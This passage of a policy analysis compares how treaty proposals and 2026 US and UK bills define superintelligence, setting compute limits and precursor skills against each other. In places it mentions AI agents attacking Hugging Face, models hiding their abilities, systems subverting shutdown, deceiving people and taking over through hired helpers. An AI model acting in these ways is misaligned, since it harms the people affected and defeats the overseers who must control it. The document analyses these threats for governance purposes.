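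His definition of superintelligence is less clear about physical work. In a table he describes it as far surpassing people "across all domains", which could include manual work such as plumbing, but elsewhere he describes it in terms of intellectual feats. He also lists "embodied intelligence", the ability to understand and act in real surroundings, among the abilities that current systems lack. He doesn't expect this to limit them permanently, since he gives a 90% chance that developers can reach human level by scaling up or combining known techniques.

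All of these definitions are performance tests, but MIRI's two texts use a different kind. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as an AI whose superhuman thinking would be enough for it to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". MIRI's technical governance team kept this wording in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), which revises the draft into an agreement led by the United States and China.

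| Text | What counts | Type of test | Do physical tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Performance | No |
| Press release for the Statement | Outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks | Performance | No |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Matching or beating top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks | Performance | No |
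| Aguirre, superintelligence | Far surpassing people across all domains | Performance | Unclear |
| MIRI, both texts | Superhuman cognition that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Mostly consequence | Only if the destruction requires them |

### Superhuman cognition that could destroy humanity

MIRI's definition requires an AI's cognitive performance to be both superhuman and sufficient for the AI to destroy humanity.

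Suppose an AI beats every expert at all desk work but would need thousands of reliable robots, which don't exist, to kill everyone. It is superintelligent under the Statement's definition but not under MIRI's. An AI that is superhuman at biology and planning but bad at music and drawing might meet MIRI's definition if it could pay people to release a lethal virus, while falling well short of the Statement's "essentially all cognitive tasks". A swarm of armed drones with crude software would meet neither definition, however many people it could kill, because its danger doesn't come from superhuman thinking.

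Physical ability therefore matters in MIRI's definition only through the word "execute". Anyone applying the definition would first have to settle the dispute over whether an AI could take over by using people and existing machines. The answer could also change even if the AI stayed the same, for example if factories installed millions of robots that it could control.

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence more simply in their introduction, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The agreement mostly avoids making officials decide which systems meet either definition, because it regulates something they can count. Otherwise, having two definitions would be a serious flaw.

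### Limits on computation

The agreement limits how much computation developers can use to train an AI. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
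| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |

The draft treaty has the same numbers but makes a new international agency responsible for approval. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. Both texts link the limits to the definition. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, and nobody has to show what the finished system could do.

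Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they use computation because nobody can reliably predict a new AI's capabilities before it is trained. They also point out that a number leaves less room for argument than a description. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, so they did not have to agree on what made a weapon too destructive.

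A model trained at the limit of 10^24 operations would fall far short of the definition of superintelligence. Aguirre estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit, and GPT-4 scored only 27 out of 100 on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because better algorithms will get more out of each operation.

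By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and anyone can download some of them. The agreement lets people keep using existing models, so it needs a separate limit on post-training, the further training done after a model's main training run. Without one, a developer could take a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and add almost another 10^24. A developer could still try to split post-training into several runs just under 10^23 operations, but each would exceed 10^22 and need the inspectors' approval.

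Enforcement depends on hardware because chips are easier to find than software and few companies can make advanced ones. The agreement would put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The largest cluster allowed outside such a facility performs about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At full speed, it would complete 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

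Under this system, it no longer matters whether the definition of superintelligence includes physical tasks. An operation counts the same whether a developer is training a chatbot or a robot, so a company that built a general household robot could break the limit without improving AI at desk work. The agreement allows exceptions for self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and MIRI's *Summary* lists industrial automation among the narrow uses that researchers could keep working on. A robot that does one job therefore has a better chance of an exception than one that can do any chore.

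Officials would still have to make difficult judgements about which exceptions are safe, whether a monitored run shows "worrisome" abilities, and when to lift the halt. A mistake could have severe consequences, because the agreement permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against a state that tries to build superintelligence. A government that secretly trained a large model to run its factories would face the same presumption as one trying to take over the world.

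### How long a limit on computation would last

Other proposals use the same method with different numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced AI* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban above 10^24 operations, with regulation starting at 10^21. Its definition of superintelligence covers "most or all domains", not only cognitive ones, but the treaty would also ban AGI, which it defines by intellectual tasks.

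Aguirre would set the training ban at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. He would also limit an AI's running speed to 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100 chips. The speed limit covers a danger that a training limit misses, because developers can make a finished model more effective by using more computation when it runs or by running many copies together. If a developer trains a model on a larger model's output, he also counts the computation that went into the larger one, so nobody could avoid the limit by having a large model teach a small one.

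Aguirre calls computation a "blunt tool" because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He doubts that a limit on computation would prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit were quite low. He therefore relies on it mainly to prevent superintelligence. For AGI, he would require licences and make developers liable for any harm their systems cause, even if they weren't careless.

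Any fixed limit also weakens over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would, after about six years and four months, achieve as much as a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 does now. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as one estimate in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues suggests, it would take three years.

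This is why MIRI's agreement also restricts research on algorithms, a step its drafters admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Without it, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually become powerful enough to train dangerous systems, and governments could hardly monitor every computer. The computation needed could also fall suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

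### The case for halting without waiting for robots

The main argument for a cognitive trigger is that the abilities these writers fear most don't require a body. An AI needs only digital channels to do AI research, break into computers, persuade people and plan. Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can automate AI research, because they think systems with that ability could produce substantially superhuman ones within months or a few years.

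Aguirre describes feedback loops through which AI could improve itself, and their different speeds show why waiting for robots could be risky. Better hardware and data centres take years to build and a new model takes one to two years to develop, but AI systems could create their own training data in months and better software tools in days or weeks. The fastest loops need the least physical work, so AI could go through many rounds of improvement before anyone had built a useful household robot.

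Suppose AI automates AI research in 2030, within the 2028 to 2033 range that Scher and colleagues report from independent forecasters, and superintelligence follows two years later. If Rodney Brooks is right that useful humanoids won't arrive before late 2035, a trigger that required them would come about three years after superintelligence. The two-year step is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found that the software loop was probably not strong enough to sustain itself in 2026.

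Rapid self-improvement is one of several arguments for halting early. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because controlling it afterwards means controlling everybody who can run a copy. Their proposed agreement illustrates the problem, since it would not withdraw the open models that already exist. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that somebody may leak or steal it.

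Delay would also make a halt harder to enforce, because more chips would be in more places and governments that had come to see AI as strategically important might have built secret facilities. None of this depends on robots, so progress in robotics is a poor guide to how much time governments have left.

This case is strong for training but weaker for the use of finished models, because people would have some chance to shut down an AI that still depended on human workers.

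### Losing useful systems

Cognitive tests do not distinguish between a system that only answers questions and one that controls a bank account, a laboratory and a fleet of lorries. If both outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, the Statement would prohibit both, even though the first might be very useful and have little direct effect on the physical world. Aguirre himself gives the example of a research hospital where full AGI could analyse every patient's data, read each new medical paper, design treatments and manage trials. A halt would prevent this, or at least delay it.

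He replies that people could get almost all of the benefits from "Tool AI". He argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and that developers can build safer systems by leaving one of these out. A hospital could use one system to read scans and another to search the literature, with doctors connecting the results. This might work well for many medical problems, but it assumes that the combination of skills isn't what makes full AGI valuable. Scher and colleagues are more willing to accept the loss, and list forgone benefits and costs to industry and financial markets among their plan's disadvantages.

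Another weakness of the objection is that a system's reach can change much faster than its abilities. A company can connect a model to a payment system or a robot in an afternoon. A hospital's question-answering system might be harmless at first and be hiring couriers within the week. In the follow-up to Project Fetch, Claude Opus 4.7 got a robot dog working in about 12 minutes. Aguirre also warns that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous.

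The amount of risk an early halt would avoid is uncertain. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction from AI would be unacceptable, and note that other industries guard against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But the 10% figure covers all future AI, whereas the choice of trigger affects only the risk between when AI masters cognitive work and when it also masters physical work. If a tenth of the total risk falls in that period, waiting would add a risk of about 1%, which is still far too high by the standards of those other industries. Someone who thinks AI can do little harm without robots would estimate a much lower risk and be more reluctant to give up several years of medical research to avoid it.

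### A cognitive trigger that comes too late

A test that requires a system to outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks could also allow dangerous systems. Aguirre calls full AGI "a *very* high threshold" that no individual human meets, and the Statement's definition is even stricter because the system must outperform people significantly. An AI could outperform everyone in 13 of the 14 cognitive domains in the earlier example and not meet the definition because it failed at music transcription. If its strong domains included hacking, biology and AI research, its inability to transcribe music would offer very little protection.

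Two events in 2026 support this objection. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they were not better than people at essentially everything. OpenAI also concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, although the model still failed many realistic office tasks. Neither case came close to destroying humanity, but both show that AI can develop dangerous skills well before it surpasses people at all cognitive tasks.

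Supporters of the Statement can answer that it would prohibit developing superintelligence, not just the finished system, so a halt could start while systems were still far below the threshold. This is fair, but the definition describes only the finished system, so the halt needs another rule for when a developer has gone too far towards building it. The limits on computation in MIRI's agreement are one such rule. Lowering the standard from "essentially all" to "most" cognitive tasks is another, though it would also stop more of the useful systems.

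If the test included physical tasks, it would stop fewer useful systems but be even more likely to trigger too late. A list of particular dangerous skills, such as automating AI research or finding ways to attack well-defended networks, could trigger a halt before AI masters every subject. Regulators would have to test for each skill and keep the list up to date, and a developer might have already trained a dangerous system by the time regulators found out.

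### A pause whose strictness depends on physical reach

One possible compromise would separate the decision to pause from the decision about how strict the limits should be. Cognitive dominance would trigger a pause and a review, even if the system had no body. The reviewers would then assess how much the system could do in the physical world through robots, laboratories, vehicles and people it could pay or persuade. None of the texts above proposes all of this, though some of its parts already exist.

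Aguirre's system of risk tiers comes closest to counting physical abilities. AI that is weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence would face no special requirements. A system strong in two of them would need government registration before training and independent audits before release. A system strong in all three would need advance approval and a guarantee that the risk of major harm stays within set limits. Aguirre would ban any system above his limits on computation. Autonomy includes the ability to take complex actions in the real world, so physical reach can affect the tier. But a system already strong in all three stays in the same tier whether it controls only a web browser or ten thousand robots.

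MIRI's proposed agreement would let officials order a pause in a training run if they see worrying abilities or behaviour, and keep it in place until they think it is safe to continue. They wouldn't have to consider the AI's physical reach in that decision.

The table shows how a combined system might work. The categories and limits are only illustrations.

| What the reviewers find | Possible limits on use |
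|---|---|
| The system only answers questions | People may keep using the current version, with monitoring |
| It can spend money, send messages and hire people | A person must approve payments, contracts and orders for laboratory materials |
| It can run laboratories, factories or large numbers of robots | The operator disconnects it until reviewers are satisfied that people can control it |

Reviewers would have to count people as well as machines. Otherwise, a system that could hire a hundred laboratory technicians would end up in the mildest category. They would also need to consider what an operator or a thief could connect to the system later, and repeat the review as robots became cheaper.

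The compromise works much better for the use of AI than for further training. A system with no physical reach can still help design its successor, so relaxing the limits on its training because it has no robots would leave the danger that most worries Scher and colleagues. A more sensible rule would stop further training of the system whatever its reach, and use physical reach only to decide what people may do with the existing version. The hospital could then keep its question-answering system but would have to wait for a better one.

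## The American and British bills to ban superintelligence

Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed national bans on superintelligence in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. Both bills could apply to a system without a body. The American bill mainly compares AI with human thinking, though it also includes a test based on consequences. The British bill depends on whether a system could defeat or evade the state.

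### The changing American definition

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

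Both changes raise the threshold. "Exceeds" leaves out a system that only equals people, and "most" means more than half, while "a broad range" could be less. Suppose a system is better than people in six of the 14 cognitive domains in the earlier example, equal to them in six and worse in two. It counts as superintelligence under the summary, because it matches or exceeds people in 12 domains, but not under the release, because it would have to be better in at least eight.

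The summary's earlier definition comes close to describing AGI. Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Greg Brockman was right to call that model AGI, the definition could have covered a system already on the market. The later definition is much less likely to cover Astra, which still failed many office tasks.

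Neither version specifies which people the AI must outperform. A system could outperform the average adult at law, programming and translation while doing worse than a good professional at all three. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem with the phrase "all humans". Without such a phrase, when the ban applies could depend on which people a court chose for the comparison.

Only the bill's text would have legal force. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes that text as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, also describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. The sponsors therefore seem to have removed "match" before introducing the bill.

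### Borrowed words with a different effect

Much of the phrasing comes from an older bill, or at least appears there first. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a year earlier. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

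- it can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks";
- it could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The 3 September summary repeats the second item almost word for word, along with the phrase about easy modification. So much overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

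However, Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 requires all three characteristics, while Sanders and Casar's bill requires only cognitive ability. A system that beats experts at every subject but only answers one question at a time would be superintelligence under the Sanders bill. It would not be superintelligence under S. 2938 unless somebody could easily turn it into an autonomous agent, which is often possible with language models.

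The two bills also use the definition for different purposes. S. 2938 would require companies to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a Department of Energy testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing, but it would not ban superintelligence. Officials would use the results to advise Congress on whether AI might reach superintelligence and how to respond, potentially including nationalisation. A vague definition does limited damage there, because it mainly guides what officials study. It matters more in the Sanders bill, which uses very similar wording and under which people could go to prison for up to 20 years.

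### Whether "cognitive" limits "capabilities"

The phrase "human cognitive performance and capabilities" can be read in two ways. If "cognitive" describes only "performance", a system must also exceed human capabilities in general, which could include lifting, cutting and carrying. If "cognitive" describes both nouns, only mental ability counts.

The second reading is more natural. American courts often presume that an adjective before a list of similar nouns applies to all of them. The Fourth Amendment's protection against "unreasonable searches and seizures", for example, covers only unreasonable seizures. "Human" has to apply to "capabilities", since otherwise the system would have nothing to exceed, and it would be odd for "human" to carry over but not "cognitive". The examples in S. 2938 also support this reading, since they are decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.

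A defendant could reply that courts try to give every word a meaning, and that "capabilities" adds little if it refers only to thinking. But even then, the word can still help when a developer has trained a model to hide its abilities, because capability is what a system could do and not just how it performs in a test.

The broader reading might not help the defendant, because the threshold is only "most" domains. As in the earlier example of 20 domains, a system with no physical skill can meet that threshold unless at least half of the domains are physical.

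Physical domains could also count without any test of physical skill. A system that diagnoses boiler faults better than any plumber exceeds human cognitive performance in plumbing, even though it can't do the physical work. On this reading, the system in the example might pass in all 20 domains.

### Destroying or disempowering humanity

The second branch of the American definition covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". According to Stan, the bill requires the system to be able to both plan and carry this out. This is similar to MIRI's definition, but the published descriptions of the bill include no requirement for superhuman cognition. A swarm of armed drones could therefore qualify if its software could also plan the campaign.

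Sanders and Casar also revised this branch. Their summary of 3 September covered only disempowerment, and its examples included both overthrowing and "undermining" the US government. An AI that spread convincing lies about an election might undermine a government without being able to overthrow it. The release leaves out "undermining" and adds destruction.

The word "including" is also ambiguous. A prosecutor could argue that the ability to overthrow the American government is enough, because the definition lists this as a way of disempowering humanity. A defendant could answer that people in other countries would still have power, so an overthrow counts only if it leads to everyone losing power. The prosecutor's reading would make the test much easier to meet.

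Neither the summary nor the release deals with a system that relies on people to carry out its plan. In ordinary English, a general executes a plan even though soldiers do the fighting, and a court might well apply the same reasoning to AI. But American courts tend to resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so a rule in the bill on such systems would be safer.

### The pause at 10^25 operations

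The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would begin immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, Stan reports. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

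Applying this rule doesn't require comparing an AI with people. Its computation limit is a tenth of the one in S. 2938, but ten times the level at which MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training. Aguirre estimates that even GPT-4 took enough computation to exceed the limit.

The pause would affect robots much less than chatbots. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a small piece of text or other data. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has about 4.9 billion parameters, so reaching 10^25 operations would take roughly 340 trillion tokens, far more than its developers are likely to use on a model of that size. Robotics companies could therefore keep improving such models while work on the largest language models stopped. That might be good for industry, but it could also shorten the period when AI still depends on human workers.

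The end of the pause depends partly on whether the president is willing to staff the department. Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A president with that view could try to end the pause quickly by filling posts and issuing weak rules, while one who wanted to stop AI development could prolong it by leaving posts empty.

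### American precursor characteristics

The bill also covers systems that have not reached superintelligence but show what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill also targets recursive self-improvement, Casar told reporters, and neither this nor the abilities Roll Call lists require a body.

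Accounts differ on what would happen to a system that had one of these abilities. Roll Call reports that the bill bans such systems, while Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. The sponsors' documents of 3 September also differ. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that can subvert shutdown commands in the ban, but under the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of that ability.

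The difference matters most for deception. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people barely noticed when an AI gave them false information. If the capacity to deceive humans were enough for a ban, the bill could cover many existing chatbots, including ones with no superhuman abilities.

### The British consequence test

ControlAI wrote its draft with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It published the draft before the bill was introduced in Parliament, so the wording that Sobel presented may differ.

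Clause 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence entirely by its potential effects. An AI system qualifies if it can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities in their work. The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

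The clause doesn't require comparing a system with people. A system could outperform every scientist and composer and still not qualify because it couldn't get past the police. A much narrower system could qualify if it was extremely good at breaking into military networks. The drone swarm might qualify too, even with fairly crude software, if the software could adapt its behaviour in ways its developers hadn't fully specified, as clause 2 requires of any AI system.

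Some of the verbs set a low standard, since any successful fraudster circumvents the police. The draft therefore relies on the requirement of serious damage to national security to exclude ordinary crime, but it doesn't define "serious". It is also unclear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. An AI that could disable a police force but not the army would be superintelligence only if defeating one authority is enough.

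Because the broad wording is a consequence test, drafters do not have to predict whether a dangerous AI would use robots, hackers or bribed officials.

### British precursor skills

Waiting for proof that an AI can defeat the state would be very risky, so clause 5 lists four skills that suggest a system is getting close. The Home Secretary could add others.

| Precursor skill | What the system must be able to do independently |
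|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems or networks |
| Human manipulation | Persuade, manipulate or deceive people into seriously harmful actions |
| Acquiring money | Obtain or control enough money, credit or business income to buy services, staff or other resources |
| Developing high-risk technology | Design, make, modify or procure dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or robots that can cause physical harm |

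"Manipulation" here means influencing people, not handling objects. Only the last skill involves physical ability, and a system can have that skill without a body, because procuring a dangerous robot is enough. The drafters count access to physical tools instead of dexterity, which fits the concern about danger much better than testing dexterity with tasks such as folding shirts.

Having one of these skills doesn't make a system superintelligent under clause 3. The skills' main legal effect comes from clause 7, which treats activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of them as activities designed to facilitate superintelligence. Anyone who intentionally engages in such activities commits an offence. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

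If the improvement was accidental, prosecutors could still try to prove recklessness. If the company's work materially improved a precursor skill, clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or facilitating its development. Prosecutors would also have to show that the company failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

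ControlAI separately classifies automated AI research and development as a "precursor accelerant". Intentional work on it is an offence with the same maximum penalties as developing superintelligence. This offence applies much earlier than one that would require proof that the resulting system could defeat the armed forces.

### When people only follow the system's directions

Clause 5(4) prevents an AI from escaping most of clause 5 by using human helpers, which the word "independently" could otherwise have allowed. A system still acts independently if a person's part is nominal, or "limited to providing resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system". More generally, a capability counts as the system's own unless people meaningfully direct or control the important steps.

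If an AI tells a technician which chemicals to buy, how to mix them and what to do when the mixture turns cloudy, and the technician simply follows the instructions, the capability is the AI's own. It isn't the AI's own when a chemist asks for advice, rejects some of it and decides each step. The same is probably true of the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, despite their inexperience, because they worked out for themselves what to ask and do.

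A person who sets only the overall goal may not have enough control to change the result. If someone tells an AI to "make money" and the AI chooses the business, hires the staff and directs their work, clause 5(4) would probably treat the skill as the AI's. Investigators would need records of who made which decisions. This could be difficult to establish, since researchers who looked at job listings on RentAHuman often couldn't tell whether a person was behind an AI agent's account.

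The rule concerns whose capability it is, however well the helpers do the work. It places no duty on the helpers, but they could be liable under a different clause if their work contributed to an offence under the bill, for example by helping to develop a banned system. To defend themselves, they would have to prove that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

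Clause 5(4) applies only "for the purposes of this section", so it does not cover clause 3. A developer could argue that the drafters deliberately left the rule out of clause 3, so a system that needs hired people to defeat the police doesn't have that capability itself. A prosecutor could answer that clause 3 doesn't include the word "independently", so it doesn't matter how much the people contribute as long as the damage results from the system's capabilities. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but ControlAI could settle the question by applying clause 5(4) to the whole bill.

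### One system under both bills

Suppose a company with offices in both countries uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a system. The system outperforms the best people at all desk work, including programming, finance and computer security. It has no robot, but it can spend the company's money and hire people online. It hasn't harmed anyone.

| Rule | Does it cover the system? | What someone would have to show |
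|---|---|---|
| US ban, first branch | Very probably | It exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities in most domains |
| US ban, second branch | Uncertain | It could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| US pause | Yes | Training took at least 10^25 operations |
| UK clause 3 | Uncertain | It could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities |
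| UK clause 5 | Yes, for at least two skills | It can break into networks or acquire substantial money without meaningful human control |

The pause would be easiest to apply, since the company's training records should be enough to show whether it covers a system. The first branch of the American ban requires only a fair comparison with people, so prosecutors wouldn't need to show that the system could hire anyone or do harm, but they would have to justify their list of domains and their choice of human experts.

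The second branch is much harder to prove. Prosecutors might have to show, without letting the system try, that it could find enough skilled helpers, direct them quickly, persuade them to cooperate and avoid detection. If a jury were 90% sure of each of these four points, and the points were independent, it would be only about 66% sure (0.9^4) that the whole plan could succeed, which is well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

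British prosecutors would face a similar problem under clause 3. Evidence that the system could break into police and military networks would be more useful to them than high scores in accountancy and law, which would not prove their case. The evidence would be especially useful if the system could do the damage without human helpers. If the only convincing plan for doing that damage involved paying people, the two sides would have to argue about the missing reference to clause 5(4).

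Clause 5 would be easier to test. Examiners could ask the system to break into a test network or run a business with a limited budget. The business task might include hiring people to deliver goods, because clause 5(4) disregards help from people who only carry out the system's directions.

Examiners would need more evidence to show that a system had the skill of human manipulation. They would have to demonstrate that it could get people to do things a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, and that the type of action didn't materially limit this ability. A system that divided a dangerous plan into harmless-looking errands might lack the skill as ControlAI defines it, since a reasonable person might not foresee any harm from an errand such as collecting a parcel.

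These skills alone would not prove that the company had committed a crime, because prosecutors would also have to show that it set out to improve them or was reckless. But the minister could act earlier under Clause 29, which allows an emergency direction if the minister reasonably believes that a precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, and that a direction is necessary. The minister could then order the company to stop using the system for up to six months, even if it had broken no rule, and could renew the order after a review.

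Suppose the company removes the system's access to money, messages and networks, so that it can only answer questions. It is still superintelligent under the first American branch because its cognitive ability hasn't changed. In Britain, its owner could argue that it can no longer evade the authorities or acquire money, though a prosecutor might reply that reconnecting it would take minutes. The American definition in the summary of 3 September covers AI that someone could easily modify to qualify, but ControlAI's clause 3 has no such wording.

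### Objections to the bills

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, called the ban "a profound mistake" and argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and reduce costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replied to this kind of concern by saying that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But the first branch would ban a system that exceeded people in most domains even if a hospital used it only to answer questions, so his reply applies only to less capable AI.

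Some people who worry about superintelligence also have reservations about the American bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the danger seriously but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said others had objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the pause would begin without waiting for them.

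The British draft has a similar weakness. It does not apply to work done entirely abroad, so a company might move its development to a country without a ban. The draft would require the government to seek an international prohibition, but it can't force other countries to agree.

The broad British skills could also cover useful work. Security companies train AI to break into clients' networks so that the clients can fix weaknesses, and a developer that materially improved this skill could be committing an offence. A better version of the AI that ran Anthropic's office shop might earn enough to hire somebody, which could bring it under the skill of acquiring money. The draft expressly rules out intended benefits as a defence. Ministers could make the regulations more precise, but developers would still have to judge how much improvement was "material", and could face a life sentence if they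 were wrong.

ControlAI's draft also contains a wrong cross-reference, which lawyers could easily fix. Clause 13(9) makes it an offence to ignore the rules on precautions, but the clause that sets the fine refers to 13(7), which creates no offence and concerns the minister's duty to review an assessment.

Supporters of the American bill include several employees of AI companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of current development is an "existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times. His judgement of the danger isn't evidence that the bill's definition of superintelligence would stop AI at the right point.

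### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

The American bill was still in committee in the autumn of 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it. Before the November elections, the sponsors urged Democrats to make the bill a top priority if the party won back both houses.

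The British government has not backed Sobel's bill. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support, because the government controls most of the House of Commons' time.
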